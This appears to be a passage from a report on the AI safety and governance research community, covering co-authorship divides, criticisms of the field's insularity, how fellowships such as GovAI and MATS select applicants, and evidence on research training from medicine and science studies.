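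A more basic problem with the labels is that a joint paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it. A purely safety author can therefore never have written with a purely ethics author, because their paper would have changed the label of at least one of them. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in clustering, so the comparison would show some divide even if researchers chose their co-authors without regard to field.

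Another of Roytburg and Miller's figures suggests a weaker divide. They classed 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers as mixed, although a single stray keyword could be enough for that classification. A divide probably exists, but 83.1 per cent is a poor measure of its depth. The sample also covers mainly technical conferences and leaves out journals and reports, where governance researchers publish much of their work.

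Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The safety papers include work from GovAI and other governance institutes as well as technical laboratories. Ethics and safety researchers showed the familiar difference in emphasis between present harms and future risks, but both groups raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance mechanisms. The two groups therefore have plenty of subjects for joint papers, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study whether the researchers know each other.

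In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) found a wider gap. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and reported that 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Part of the gap comes from their definition of ethics research as work on the harms AI causes to people and groups. Their finding on race is harder to explain this way. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central, even though an AI system that many people rely on could fail some racial groups far more often than others.

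### Researchers on global catastrophes

Long-term AI governance also overlaps with the study of global catastrophic risk, which covers pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to a large part of humanity. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) found 3,437 documents in the OpenAlex database that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They grouped documents that cite many of the same sources and discarded irrelevant groups. This left ten clusters, including ones on artificial intelligence, climate change and pandemics.

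Every cluster shared at least some references with every other, and the overlap was especially large between AI and the field's founding texts. An economist in Nairobi can cite Bostrom without having met anyone from Oxford, however, so shared references show what people read but don't establish that they know each other.

People in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed around 60 per cent of the publications. About 75 per cent of authors were men, and none of the ten most prolific was a woman. Many of those ten worked at a few institutes, including FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Jehn and colleagues point out that this concentration makes it easier for researchers to gather in those places and harder for people elsewhere to start.

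Not all of this applies to AI governance. Small groups of authors dominated the clusters on founding texts and food security, but not the other clusters, including the one on AI. The cluster called "Governance" is largely about geoengineering. Neither this review nor Roytburg and Miller's study maps the ties among AI governance researchers.

### What happens when a star collaborator dies

Maps of co-authors can't show whether connections make people more productive, because able people attract both collaborators and success. To avoid this problem, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57, while still active in research. Such deaths are unrelated to how well a co-author's career is going. The scientists had an average of about 47 co-authors each. The researchers compared these co-authors with similar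 scientists whose own eminent collaborators had not died.

After a star's death, the co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8 per cent, counting papers in more prestigious journals more heavily. The decline became statistically significant after three or four years and showed no sign of reversing. Azoulay and colleagues still found a smaller decline when they excluded papers written with the star, so the survivors' other work had suffered too.

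The economists conclude that co-authors mainly lost a source of ideas. Those who had worked on the topics most similar to the star's suffered a larger loss, about 12 per cent. There was only weak evidence that stars mattered because they helped co-authors get funding and meet useful people. Co-authors suffered no significant extra loss if the star had ties to the panels that review federal grant applications or was more central in the network of elite scientists.

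Co-authors at the same institution as the star fared no worse than those elsewhere, which suggests that sharing a workplace may matter less than expected, though the economists warn that this result mixes several effects. Co-authors whose names always came in the middle of the author list, usually a sign of a minor role in the life sciences, suffered no net loss, so working together on a paper seems to matter more than being listed on it together.

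Mohnen (2022), in *Stars and Brokers*, found a larger role for connections. She measured how much each medical scientist depended on a star co-author for access to scientists they couldn't reach through anyone else. When the star's value on this measure was one standard deviation higher, the co-author's annual publications fell by a further 10 per cent after the star died. The two results are compatible because a star can be central to the whole network without being any particular co-author's only route to the rest of it. Mira provides that only route.

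Azoulay and colleagues provide good causal evidence that losing a collaborator can do lasting damage, but they studied established faculty at medical schools. Their estimate is of little use for judging what a junior fellow loses when a supervisor leaves. A supervisor who changes jobs can also still be contacted, unlike the collaborators in the study, who had died.

### The criticism that the community is closed

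Strong ties have a drawback if everyone in a group trusts the same people and reads the same things. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that several overlapping groups have merged into one AI safety "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas come from the study of existential risk; from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

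Ahmed and colleagues examined four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. In their opening example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums, so one community has shaped the student's concerns, career and reading.

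Prizes and career programmes could work in a similar way. Whoever runs a competition chooses the question and the judges, so entrants learn what the organisers consider a good answer. Fellows learn this from a supervisor over three months. Ahmed and colleagues add that members of the community now work across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which lets them keep contributing to the global debate about AI.

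Their analysis describes one community, and they chose not to examine parallel ones, such as AI ethics, in depth. It therefore can't establish that AI safety is more closed than other fields. Economists also have favourite forums, prizes and career ladders. The criticism would be serious if there were evidence that the ties lead people into shared errors, for instance because the reviewers of a forecast learned their assumptions from the person who made it. In that case, agreement among ten experts might be little stronger as evidence than the opinion of one.

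Insiders have raised similar concerns. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp, then working at FHI and its Cambridge counterpart, called for existential risk studies to diversify. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

There is some evidence from biology that a close group of collaborators can keep outsiders away. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published far fewer articles in these subfields, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more on average, and these additional articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The ties that helped the collaborators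 may also have discouraged good newcomers.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, offers the best available reply to the charge of uniformity. Many of the experts held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but McLean met more opposition to such views than he expected, and found the field more divided than an outsider might think. However, 17 people is a small sample, and members of a community can argue fiercely with each other while ignoring outsiders. When someone posted the introduction to Ahmed and colleagues' paper on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, the only criticism in the three comments was that the text was hard to read.

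## How programmes recruit, select and place people

Whom the training programmes admit partly determines whether the community stays closed. A trade lawyer who wants to work on export controls on AI chips, for example, will probably take a course, apply for fellowships and, if she gets one, use it to persuade an employer to hire her. Most applicants never get a fellowship, and the programmes have only a rough idea which of them would have done well.

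### From first contact to interview

Taking a course lets people find out whether they like the subject without much commitment. Several organisations teach introductory courses online. GovAI's policy course takes five hours a week and is free to people who already work in American policy. A completed course is evidence of interest, but employers learn little from it about how good someone's work would be.

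Nadia next applies for GovAI's summer fellowship in London. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, applicants first make a written submission. Selected candidates complete an automated assessment of about 20 minutes, and those who pass do a paid work test from home. GovAI then interviews the finalists remotely. For 2026, it planned the work tests for January, the interviews for February and the decisions for March, with a start date of 8 June. Applications for the 2027 fellowship, which lasts twelve weeks, close on 22 November 2026, 28 weeks before it starts.

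GovAI judges applicants on the quality of their work, their expertise, their judgement and their fit with the team. It particularly values strong reasoning and concise writing. Judgement means being able to choose between research directions and sense which are feasible. Fit includes openness to feedback, comfort in expressing uncertainty and a serious interest in an AI governance career. GovAI has no strict degree requirements, so Nadia's knowledge of trade law could count as much as a doctorate in political science.

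The work test is the step most like the job. It also gives everyone the same problem, whereas a written application favours people who know what the organisers hope to read. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* describes the same steps for non-research applicants, but GovAI looks for excellence in their own line of work.

### Where applicants drop out

The number of offers equals the number of applicants multiplied by the pass rate at each stage. GovAI's announcements do not include pass rates. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives them for its summer 2026 fellowship, which is mostly technical but has governance tracks.

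MATS used a language model to screen out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and then to score the rest against written criteria. People with high enough scores could apply to particular supervisors. The supervisors invited some of them to a work test or an interview and ranked the ones they wanted. For all applicants together, the sum was:

2,203 × 0.904 × 0.404 × 0.646 × 0.364 × 0.667 ≈ 126 offers

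So 90.4 per cent passed the minimum screen, and 40.4 per cent of those scored high enough to reach the supervisors. Supervisors invited 64.6 per cent of that group to a test or interview and ranked 36.4 per cent of the people they invited. Two-thirds of the ranked applicants got an offer, and the others went on a waiting list. The governance tracks looked like this, with each percentage showing the share of the previous row that got through:

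| Stage | All applicants | Interested in policy and strategy | Interested in technical governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 445 | 373 |
| Passed the minimum screen | 1,991 (90%) | 402 (90%) | 341 (91%) |
| Reached the supervisors | 804 (40%) | 201 (50%) | 157 (46%) |
| Ranked by a supervisor | 189 (24%) | 30 (15%) | 25 (16%) |
| Received an offer | 126 (67%) | 17 (57%) | 20 (80%) |

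Of the 2,077 people who got no offer, 1,187 did not get past the scoring stage, before any supervisor had looked at them. Governance applicants did slightly better than average at scoring but worse with supervisors. The weaker result with supervisors may have more to do with how few governance places MATS had than with the applicants. Applicants could also choose several tracks, so some of the 17 offers in the policy column may have been for technical projects.

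Language models did much of the early marking, but under MATS's guidance, applicants may not use them to write any part of an application unless a form explicitly allows it.

Many rejected applicants try again. About 26 per cent of applicants to MATS's summer 2026 programme had applied before, according to its *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Other programmes are at least as hard to enter. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the acceptance rate of many AI safety research fellowships below 3 per cent.

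### How much a good score is worth

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 30 places, and their application scores have a correlation of 0.4 with how well they would later perform, where 0 would mean the scores were useless and 1 would mean they were perfect. Suppose scores and performance both follow a bell curve and both are measured in standard deviations. About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.

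The top 3 per cent of applicants score more than 1.88 standard deviations above the mean, and 2.27 above it on average. Multiplying 2.27 by the correlation of 0.4 gives their expected performance, which is about 0.9 standard deviations above the average applicant's. A person at that level would outperform about 82 per cent of applicants, so selection helps a lot even when scores predict performance only moderately well.

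It helps much less near the cut-off. If Nadia just misses a place and the last person admitted scored 0.1 standard deviations higher, or about seven ranks, the expected difference in their performance is only 0.04 standard deviations. The admitted person has about a 51 per cent chance of doing better than Nadia.

The programme would also miss most of the 30 applicants who would perform best. It would admit four or five of them, while a lottery would admit about one, so the scores do help. Attracting another 1,000 equally good applicants for the same 30 places would raise the fellows' expected performance by only about 0.1 standard deviations, and people would have to write and read another 1,000 applications.

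### Whether 0.4 is realistic

The best evidence comes from technical AI safety. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares application data with supervisors' ratings of fellows during the programme, for three cohorts with 55 to 67 usable cases each. The application data accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51, so 0.4 is a reasonable guess for the correlation.

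These figures could be too high or too low. MATS fitted its formula to the same small groups on which it measured the fit, which exaggerates the correlation. But only admitted fellows have ratings, so the comparison leaves out the applicants with the weakest scores, who might have struggled most. This makes the scores look less useful than they are. The ratings are also a rough measure of performance. MATS (2026) reports that supervisors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to do so on all four, which it attributes to a halo effect.

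The missing applicants matter even more for a coding test that MATS used for several years. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that a randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70 to 78 per cent of the time. Among the fellows, however, test scores had almost no relation to supervisors' ratings, with correlations of -0.11, -0.18 and 0.02. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

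That conclusion may go too far, because applicants with poor coding scores usually got in only if something else about them was impressive. Those other strengths can offset weak coding in the fellows' ratings, even if the test identifies better researchers among all applicants. To settle the question, MATS would have to admit some people without regard to their coding scores and see how they did.

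Selection seems to be hard in other professions too. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues compared doctors' application data with their later assessments in five emergency-medicine training programmes and reported no correlation between the two.

### One researcher's ratings of 60 newcomers

People also judge newcomers informally, at conferences and in first conversations. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) describes how an anonymous senior researcher assessed 60 junior people, all of whom the researcher had met before 2021 and who already cared about AI safety when they met. The researcher rated, on a ten-point scale, how promising each person had seemed when they met and how promising each seemed at the time of rating.

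The ratings rose by only 0.05 points on average. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points, which is large given that most ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who now seemed most promising had originally struck the researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

The correlation between the old and new ratings depends on their spread, which the researcher did not report. If the standard deviation was 1.25 points both times, the correlation was about 0.4, as in the example. If it was 1 point, the correlation was close to zero. The researcher also reconstructed the early ratings from memory, and someone who knows how a career turned out may remember their early judgment as more accurate than it was.

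Longer observation helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. Beth Barnes, who ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center at the time of LawrenceC's post, contributed her own experience to it. She had never reached the interview stage for an internship at a big technology company, and an AI laboratory had declined to extend her fixed-term role and offered her a very junior operations job. Later, as a manager, she was often very uncertain about candidates even after extended work trials. She wanted to know how fast they would improve, which is harder to judge than their current ability, and their results depended on how much attention she had given them.

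### Selecting for shared opinions

Programmes also select for motivation, and may exclude people for the wrong reasons when they do. MATS asked its summer 2026 applicants to rank the risks from AI, then scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that supervisors ranked 15.1 per cent of the applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8 per cent of those who scored in the bottom fifth. Most of this gap arose before the applications reached the supervisors.

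A high score may show that an applicant has read widely and thought about the subject, but it may also show that they know what people in the field believe. An applicant with a well-argued but unusual view of the risks would lose points. Ahmed and colleagues raise roughly this concern when they describe the community as reinforcing its own assumptions. MATS could check for this by having someone read a sample of the low-scoring answers and judge the reasoning.

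### Why employers value a fellowship

Suppose Nadia gets into a three-month fellowship and finishes it. An employer who has never met her can infer something about her ability, even if she learned nothing during the fellowship.

The economist Michael Spence explained how this can work in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In a version with invented numbers, strong workers are worth £60,000 a year to an employer and weak ones £40,000, but the employer can't tell them apart. A qualification teaches nothing, and the effort of getting it is equivalent to losing £10,000 for a strong worker and £30,000 for a weak one. Suppose the employer assumes that only strong workers have the qualification, and so pays £60,000 to anyone who has it and £40,000 to everyone else. The extra £20,000 is worth the effort for strong workers but not for weak ones, so only strong workers get the qualification and the employer's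 assumption is correct.

The model depends on the difference in cost between strong and weak workers. If the qualification cost strong workers only £5,000 and weak ones £15,000, both would get it and the employer would learn nothing from it. Fellowships are selective, so a fellow's credential also reflects the organisers' screening, including the work test and interview that a later employer may not have time to repeat.

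The credential can also help fellows reach experts during the fellowship. In ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, one 2023 fellow said that the Cambridge-based programme had provided "the time and legitimacy to speak to experts". ERA chose which testimonials to publish, but officials plausibly answer emails from a research fellow more readily than from a stranger.

### References from people the employer knows

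An employer can learn much more from Nadia's supervisor than from the fellowship's name. The supervisor has watched Nadia work for three months and can compare her with previous fellows. If the employer has hired on the supervisor's advice before, he also knows how generous her references tend to be. She has a reason to be honest, because he will discount her next recommendation if this one turns out badly. He has no such check on an unfamiliar referee in Lisbon, who may describe everyone as outstanding.

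Asking for references appears to help people who already know someone in the field. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that in summer 2026, supervisors ranked 19.6 per cent of the applicants who named a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2 per cent of the others. The gap exaggerates the effect of the reference, because people who dropped out early had often not named any referees. Applicants with a referee from a government or policy organisation had a smaller advantage, 12.2 per cent against 8.3, although MATS's commentary describes such referees as a disadvantage.

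There is less evidence that fellows with insider references do better work. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares 86 fellows from an earlier cohort. Mentors gave those with a referee at an AI safety organisation an average rating of 7.65 out of ten, and the others 7.31. In a smaller group of 59, adding referee type to the reviewers' scores did not improve the prediction of fellows' ratings. One cohort is not conclusive, but a reviewer who has read the application carefully may gain little from knowing that the applicant has a contact in the field.

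### What screening saves, and what it costs

A fellowship also saves employers time. Suppose ten organisations each want to hire a junior researcher, and the same 400 people apply to all of them. LawrenceC says UC Berkeley expects first-round reviewers for its AI doctorate to spend about ten minutes on each application. At that rate, the organisations spend 667 hours on first readings. If one fellowship reads the 400 applications and each organisation then reads only the 20 it selects, the total falls to 100 hours. The fellowship saves this time even if every fellow would have found a job without it.

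But organisations that rely on the same fellowship share its mistakes. If ten employers judged Nadia separately, one might notice what the others had missed, but if the fellowship they all rely on rejects her, none of them sees her application. In summer 2026, MATS partly centralised its own selection by replacing separate reviews by each supervisor's group with a central one in the early rounds. The change presumably saved supervisors a lot of reading, but it made a mistake in the central scoring more harmful to the applicant.

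As well as lending fellows its name, GovAI has a referral pipeline, which it wants to expand. It is also considering career support that continues after the fellowship. On its applied track, organisations such as the UK's AI Security Institute and Longview Philanthropy have proposed projects for fellows, which lets possible employers see the fellows' work first-hand.

### Where fellows go next

Christopher Clay's forum post *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, probably from late 2025, describes the largest public dataset on what happens to fellows. Clay examined 647 profiles of current and former participants in nine fellowships that could lead directly to a job. Of these, 118 were from GovAI, and the rest were from fellowships in technical safety, governance, policy placements and journalism.

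| Fellowship | Profiles | Had done another fellowship before | Did another afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos (European policy) | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship after ERA as before it, while the pattern for MATS was the reverse. This suggests that some people use ERA as a stepping stone to other programmes. The strongest links on the governance side all involved GovAI, which shared 13 alumni with ERA, 9 with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and 7 with Talos. These add up to 29, but only 24 GovAI alumni had done another fellowship, so either some had done several or Clay counted some of them twice.

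Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that some people need six months to change careers and others need three. Individual cases partly support the commenter. Claire Dennis studied the UN's possible role in AI governance at ERA in 2023, was later a Research Scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. At least five of the 28 people in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* had already held a research fellowship in AI safety or governance. One of them, Calvin Duff, was already well into a career when he began his GovAI fellowship, having spent a decade in the British Foreign Office.

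The dataset has serious gaps. Clay found only people who mentioned a fellowship on LinkedIn, and people are more likely to mention a prestigious one. His profiles include people still in a programme, who have not yet had the chance to do another, so the 11.1 per cent figure is probably too low. He estimated by eye that about 80 per cent of alumni still worked in AI safety, without formally defining what counted as such work. He also estimated that 4.5 per cent, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, which some funders would count as a bad outcome.

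### What a narrow rejection does to a career

Two studies of research grants use near-miss comparisons of applicants just above and just below the cutoff. If these applicants are about equally good, any large difference in their later careers must come from what happened after the decision.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding*, used review scores to compare recent PhDs who fell just above the funding threshold for early-career grants in the Netherlands with those who fell just below it. Over the following eight years, the narrow winners accumulated more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. They found no evidence that the gap came from what the winners had achieved with the first grant. Having won a grant seems to have helped them win others. Part of the gap also arose because people who missed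 out applied for later grants less often.

*Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) reports a more encouraging result for unsuccessful applicants. The study followed junior scientists who had applied for a major type of grant from the US National Institutes of Health. Narrowly missing a grant made scientists more likely to disappear permanently from the agency's system, but those who persevered later produced more highly cited work than the narrow winners did. The departure of weaker scientists did not seem to explain the whole difference, and the researchers suggest that the setback itself made some people do better work.

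The findings are compatible because the Dutch study measured funding and the American one measured the impact of people who stayed. Committees may keep rewarding a past winner whose research is no better than a past loser's. A credential can therefore change a career without reflecting greater ability, and those who lose out include good researchers who stop applying.

A fellowship provides less money than these grants, but it also provides a supervisor and contacts, so its effect could be smaller or larger. Fellowship programmes have not yet published their own near-miss comparisons. LawrenceC had spoken to a few people who gave up on AI safety after rejections from MATS and another programme. Returning applicants to MATS do better than first-time applicants on average, but this may be because the people who came closest are the most likely to try again. If Nadia narrowly misses a place,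 the American study gives her only a weak reason to persist, because it followed established grant applicants rather than people trying to enter a field.

### When many people have a fellowship

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from AI safety research fellowships in 2026 alone. As the number grows, employers can infer less from the fact that someone has been a fellow. The earlier example shows why. If scores have a correlation of 0.4 with performance, and programmes admit the highest scorers from a fixed group of applicants, then average performance, in standard deviations from the mean of all applicants, changes as follows:

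| Share who get a fellowship | Average performance of fellows | Average performance of everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | +0.91 | -0.03 |
| 10% | +0.70 | -0.08 |
| 30% | +0.46 | -0.20 |

The fellows' average falls by half as their share grows from 3 to 30 per cent. The average for everyone else also falls, because the programmes have taken more of the strong candidates. Employers therefore have less reason to be impressed by a fellowship and slightly more reason to be suspicious of an applicant without one. People may then seek a fellowship mainly to avoid looking worse than other applicants, even if they would learn more in an ordinary job.

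Repeated applications have a similar effect. In the example, someone of average ability has a 2 per cent chance of getting into a programme that admits the top 3 per cent, and someone two standard deviations above average has a 12 per cent chance. If both apply to ten such programmes, and the programmes' mistakes are independent, their chances of at least one offer rise to 18 and 72 per cent. The stronger applicant is then four times as likely to get an offer, down from six times with a single application. The field still benefits on balance, because far fewer excellent people end up without an offer. In practice the programmes would read similar CVs and repeat some of one another's mistakes, so both chances would rise by less.

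The number of activities an applicant has done seems to matter little to selectors. MATS counted how many kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses and research programmes, each applicant reported. When it compared applicants whom a supervisor had ranked with those whom none had, the ranked applicant had the higher count only about 52 or 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. MATS suspects that such a count fails to distinguish one substantial project from three superficial ones, and suggests asking applicants what they have built, published or contributed. Employers who did the same would have to read some of the work, which takes longer than recognising the name of a fellowship.

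## What junior researchers learn by doing research

An employer who reads Nadia's fellowship paper on chip export controls will want to know whether she could write an equally good one on a topic the employer chooses. That depends on skills that are hard to learn from reading papers, because a finished paper leaves out most of the decisions that went into it.

Suppose a junior researcher begins by asking whether export controls on AI chips work. After a week she sees that she can't answer this in three months, because people disagree about what counts as working and the best data on smuggling are secret. She narrows the question to whether officials could check where a chip is after its sale. Readers of her paper will learn little about how she arrived at that question.

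A junior researcher studying AI chip smuggling learns to judge evidence when she finds the same estimate in four reports and traces it to one anonymous official. She learns to notice a bad argument when a colleague asks why a smuggler would leave the tracking software switched on, and she has to rewrite half the paper. She learns to put her recommendation first when a civil servant reads the draft and asks what his ministry should do, because the answer was on page 14. She could have learned from a textbook to check her sources and lead with the recommendation, but she had to do the research to learn which of her 200 sources to check.

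### The laser that nobody could build from instructions

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist, introduced the idea that scientists rely on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people can use without being able to explain it, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collins (2001) lists building lasers, developing nuclear weapons and veterinary surgery among the activities in which it matters.

The laser example comes from Collins's own fieldwork for *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed the spread of a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser was not large or especially expensive, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their scientists, and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them.

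Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed and the scientists had to go back with more questions. According to a passage from his 1985 book *Changing Order*, reproduced on the web page *Collins*, nobody succeeded when the informant was only a "middle man" who had not built a laser himself.

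One reason was that the experts didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A team that tried to follow this advice couldn't overcome the difficulties. Another British team had filed the electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the teams could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

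Not all of the missing knowledge was tacit. The laboratories were competing, and some scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing else. Early articles served mainly to establish who had been first. A later article gave far more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the American team that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors, and changed the electrode material as a result. Better instructions would have helped, but probably not enough to make the call unnecessary.

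Collins thought his findings were relevant to theoretical work too, and in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) he compares doing science to learning a language or culture. The physicists could see whether their laser worked, but a governance researcher can write a bad policy paper and never find out. Junior governance researchers therefore depend more on other people to point out mistakes, and those people may be wrong as well.

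### A fellowship as a course of training

At GovAI, Nadia would spend her first two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal with her supervisor's input. For the remaining ten weeks of the fellowship, she would work on the project, meet her supervisor weekly, attend seminars and discuss unfinished work with the other fellows. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026* follows the same plan. GovAI doesn't name a skill for every step, but most are easy to infer.

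| Step | Skill it seems meant to train | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the field | Seeing which questions are important and still open | None specific to this step |
| Writing a proposal with a supervisor | Choosing a question that one person can answer in the time | Fellows' testimonials |
| Research and weekly supervision | Judging evidence and building an argument | Studies of much longer training in medicine; the laser study, by analogy |
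| Seminars, workshops and expert Q&A sessions | Knowledge of the field and specific research skills | None specific to this step |
| Work-in-progress meetings | Finding the weak points in an argument | None specific to this step |
| Producing an output | Writing for a particular reader | Fellows' testimonials |

The testimonials come from ERA, the Cambridge programme, which has a similar format. One 2024 fellow told ERA that mentorship had rapidly improved their ability to find questions that were "impactful and tractable". A 2025 fellow said that advice from a research manager, speakers and other fellows had shifted their attention to getting their work to people at leading AI companies. These are the right skills, but ERA chose which fellows to quote, and nobody knows how much the fellows would have improved in another job.

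In the last step, Nadia would have to choose her readers as well as her subject. According to GovAI, the output may be a report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post, and research managers help fellows decide which would be most valuable. She would have to answer specialists' objections in a journal article but leave most of them out of an op-ed, so she would practise different skills in each format.

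Fellows spend little of their time with their supervisors. If each weekly meeting lasts an hour, Nadia gets about 12 hours with her supervisor in 480 hours of work, or 2.5 per cent. Most of her feedback would have to come from research managers, other fellows and people who sit near her. If the laser study applies here, GovAI should care a great deal about who those people are and whether they have done the kind of work she is attempting.

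### What research grants do for young scientists

Better evidence on research training comes from medicine, where agencies have kept records of unsuccessful applicants for decades. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency, awards postdoctoral training grants to people who have recently finished a doctorate. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) analysed all applications for these grants from 1980 to 2000 in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*.

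Jacob and Lefgren used regression discontinuity to compare the publications of applicants just above and just below the funding threshold. They estimated that a grant led to about one additional publication over the next five years, a 20 per cent increase, which implies that similar people without the grant published about five papers.

Regression discontinuity works best when the score alone decides who gets the money. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of an NIH training programme, points out that agency staff can depart from the reviewers' recommendations, and concludes that the method does not suit many funding schemes. Jacob and Lefgren got similar results from regression discontinuity and an ordinary regression, which is somewhat reassuring.

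A harder problem is that a training grant provides money and a credential as well as training. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* examined people who applied for NIH fellowships between 1996 and 2008, and found that a fellowship raised the chance of a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. The fellows may have become better scientists or, as with the Dutch grants, one award may have helped them win the next. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, gives some support to the second explanation. Award winners later received significantly more research income than similar unsuccessful applicants, but did not publish significantly more or get more citations.

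Structured training may help more than money alone. *Strengthening the clinical academic pathway*, a systematic review of schemes to help doctors and dentists into academic careers, found 14 studies that counted publications. Nine reported a significant increase, eight for academic training programmes and one for mentorship. The other five found no significant difference or did not test for one.

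### The "Yellow Berets"

The most informative study concerns physicians who trained at the NIH during the Vietnam War. The agency's Associate Training Program had recent medical graduates do research under its scientists, usually for two years. This service fulfilled a doctor's military obligation, so many people applied who would otherwise have had little interest in research.

In 2015, an archivist found boxes of index cards with the records of unsuccessful applicants, which historians had thought were lost. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2020) uses the cards to trace the careers of 3,075 men who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not.

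In the raw data, 69 per cent of attendees and 46 per cent of non-attendees took a research job after training. Attendees also published more papers over their careers, an average of 77.8 against 37.3. But they had started with stronger records, so Azoulay and colleagues estimated each applicant's chance of attending from information such as his medical school, intended hospital and early publications. They then gave more weight to attendees who had been unlikely to attend and non-attendees who had been likely to. If ten applicants each had an 80 per cent chance and eight attended, each of the eight would count as 1.25 people (1 ÷ 0.8) and each of the other two as 5 (1 ÷ 0.2), so both groups would have a total weight of ten.

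After this adjustment, attending raised the chance of a research-focused first job by 17 percentage points. It raised the number of publications after training by about 68 per cent, in an estimate that also corrects for people leaving research. These effects are much larger than those Jacob and Lefgren found, and they lasted for whole careers.

The weighting can't correct for anything the interviewers noticed that is missing from the records. Azoulay and colleagues considered using the draft lottery as a natural experiment, but applicants whose numbers were called were no more likely to attend. They argue instead that the interviews were too haphazard to identify future scientists. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, believed he had been chosen partly for his background in literature, because his interviewer's wife, a poet, had complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked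 about books. The programme's effect was also at least as large among applicants who had published nothing before applying, and the interviewers had less information about them.

This doesn't rule out selection, but selection would have to be strong to explain the whole gap. The kind of research that attendees did is harder to explain by selection or by the prestige of the NIH, which might help someone get a job but wouldn't teach him how to connect a patient's symptoms to a question in biochemistry. Bethesda scientists emphasised moving between patients and the laboratory, and their former trainees continued to do this, with a particularly large increase in basic science papers.

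Attendees also later trained more researchers who won the NIH's main type of independent grant, an average of 0.76 each, compared with 0.21 for non-attendees. These figures are not adjusted for the two groups' different starting points. The researchers whom attendees trained could matter as much to building a field as attendees' own papers.

### Two years in a laboratory and three months in an office

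Azoulay and colleagues estimated that people who stayed at the NIH for two years published 49 per cent more than non-attendees, and those who stayed for three or more published 106 per cent more. A twelve-week fellowship is about 11.5 per cent as long as two years, so if the effect grew in proportion to time, twelve weeks would raise output by about 6 per cent (49 × 0.115).

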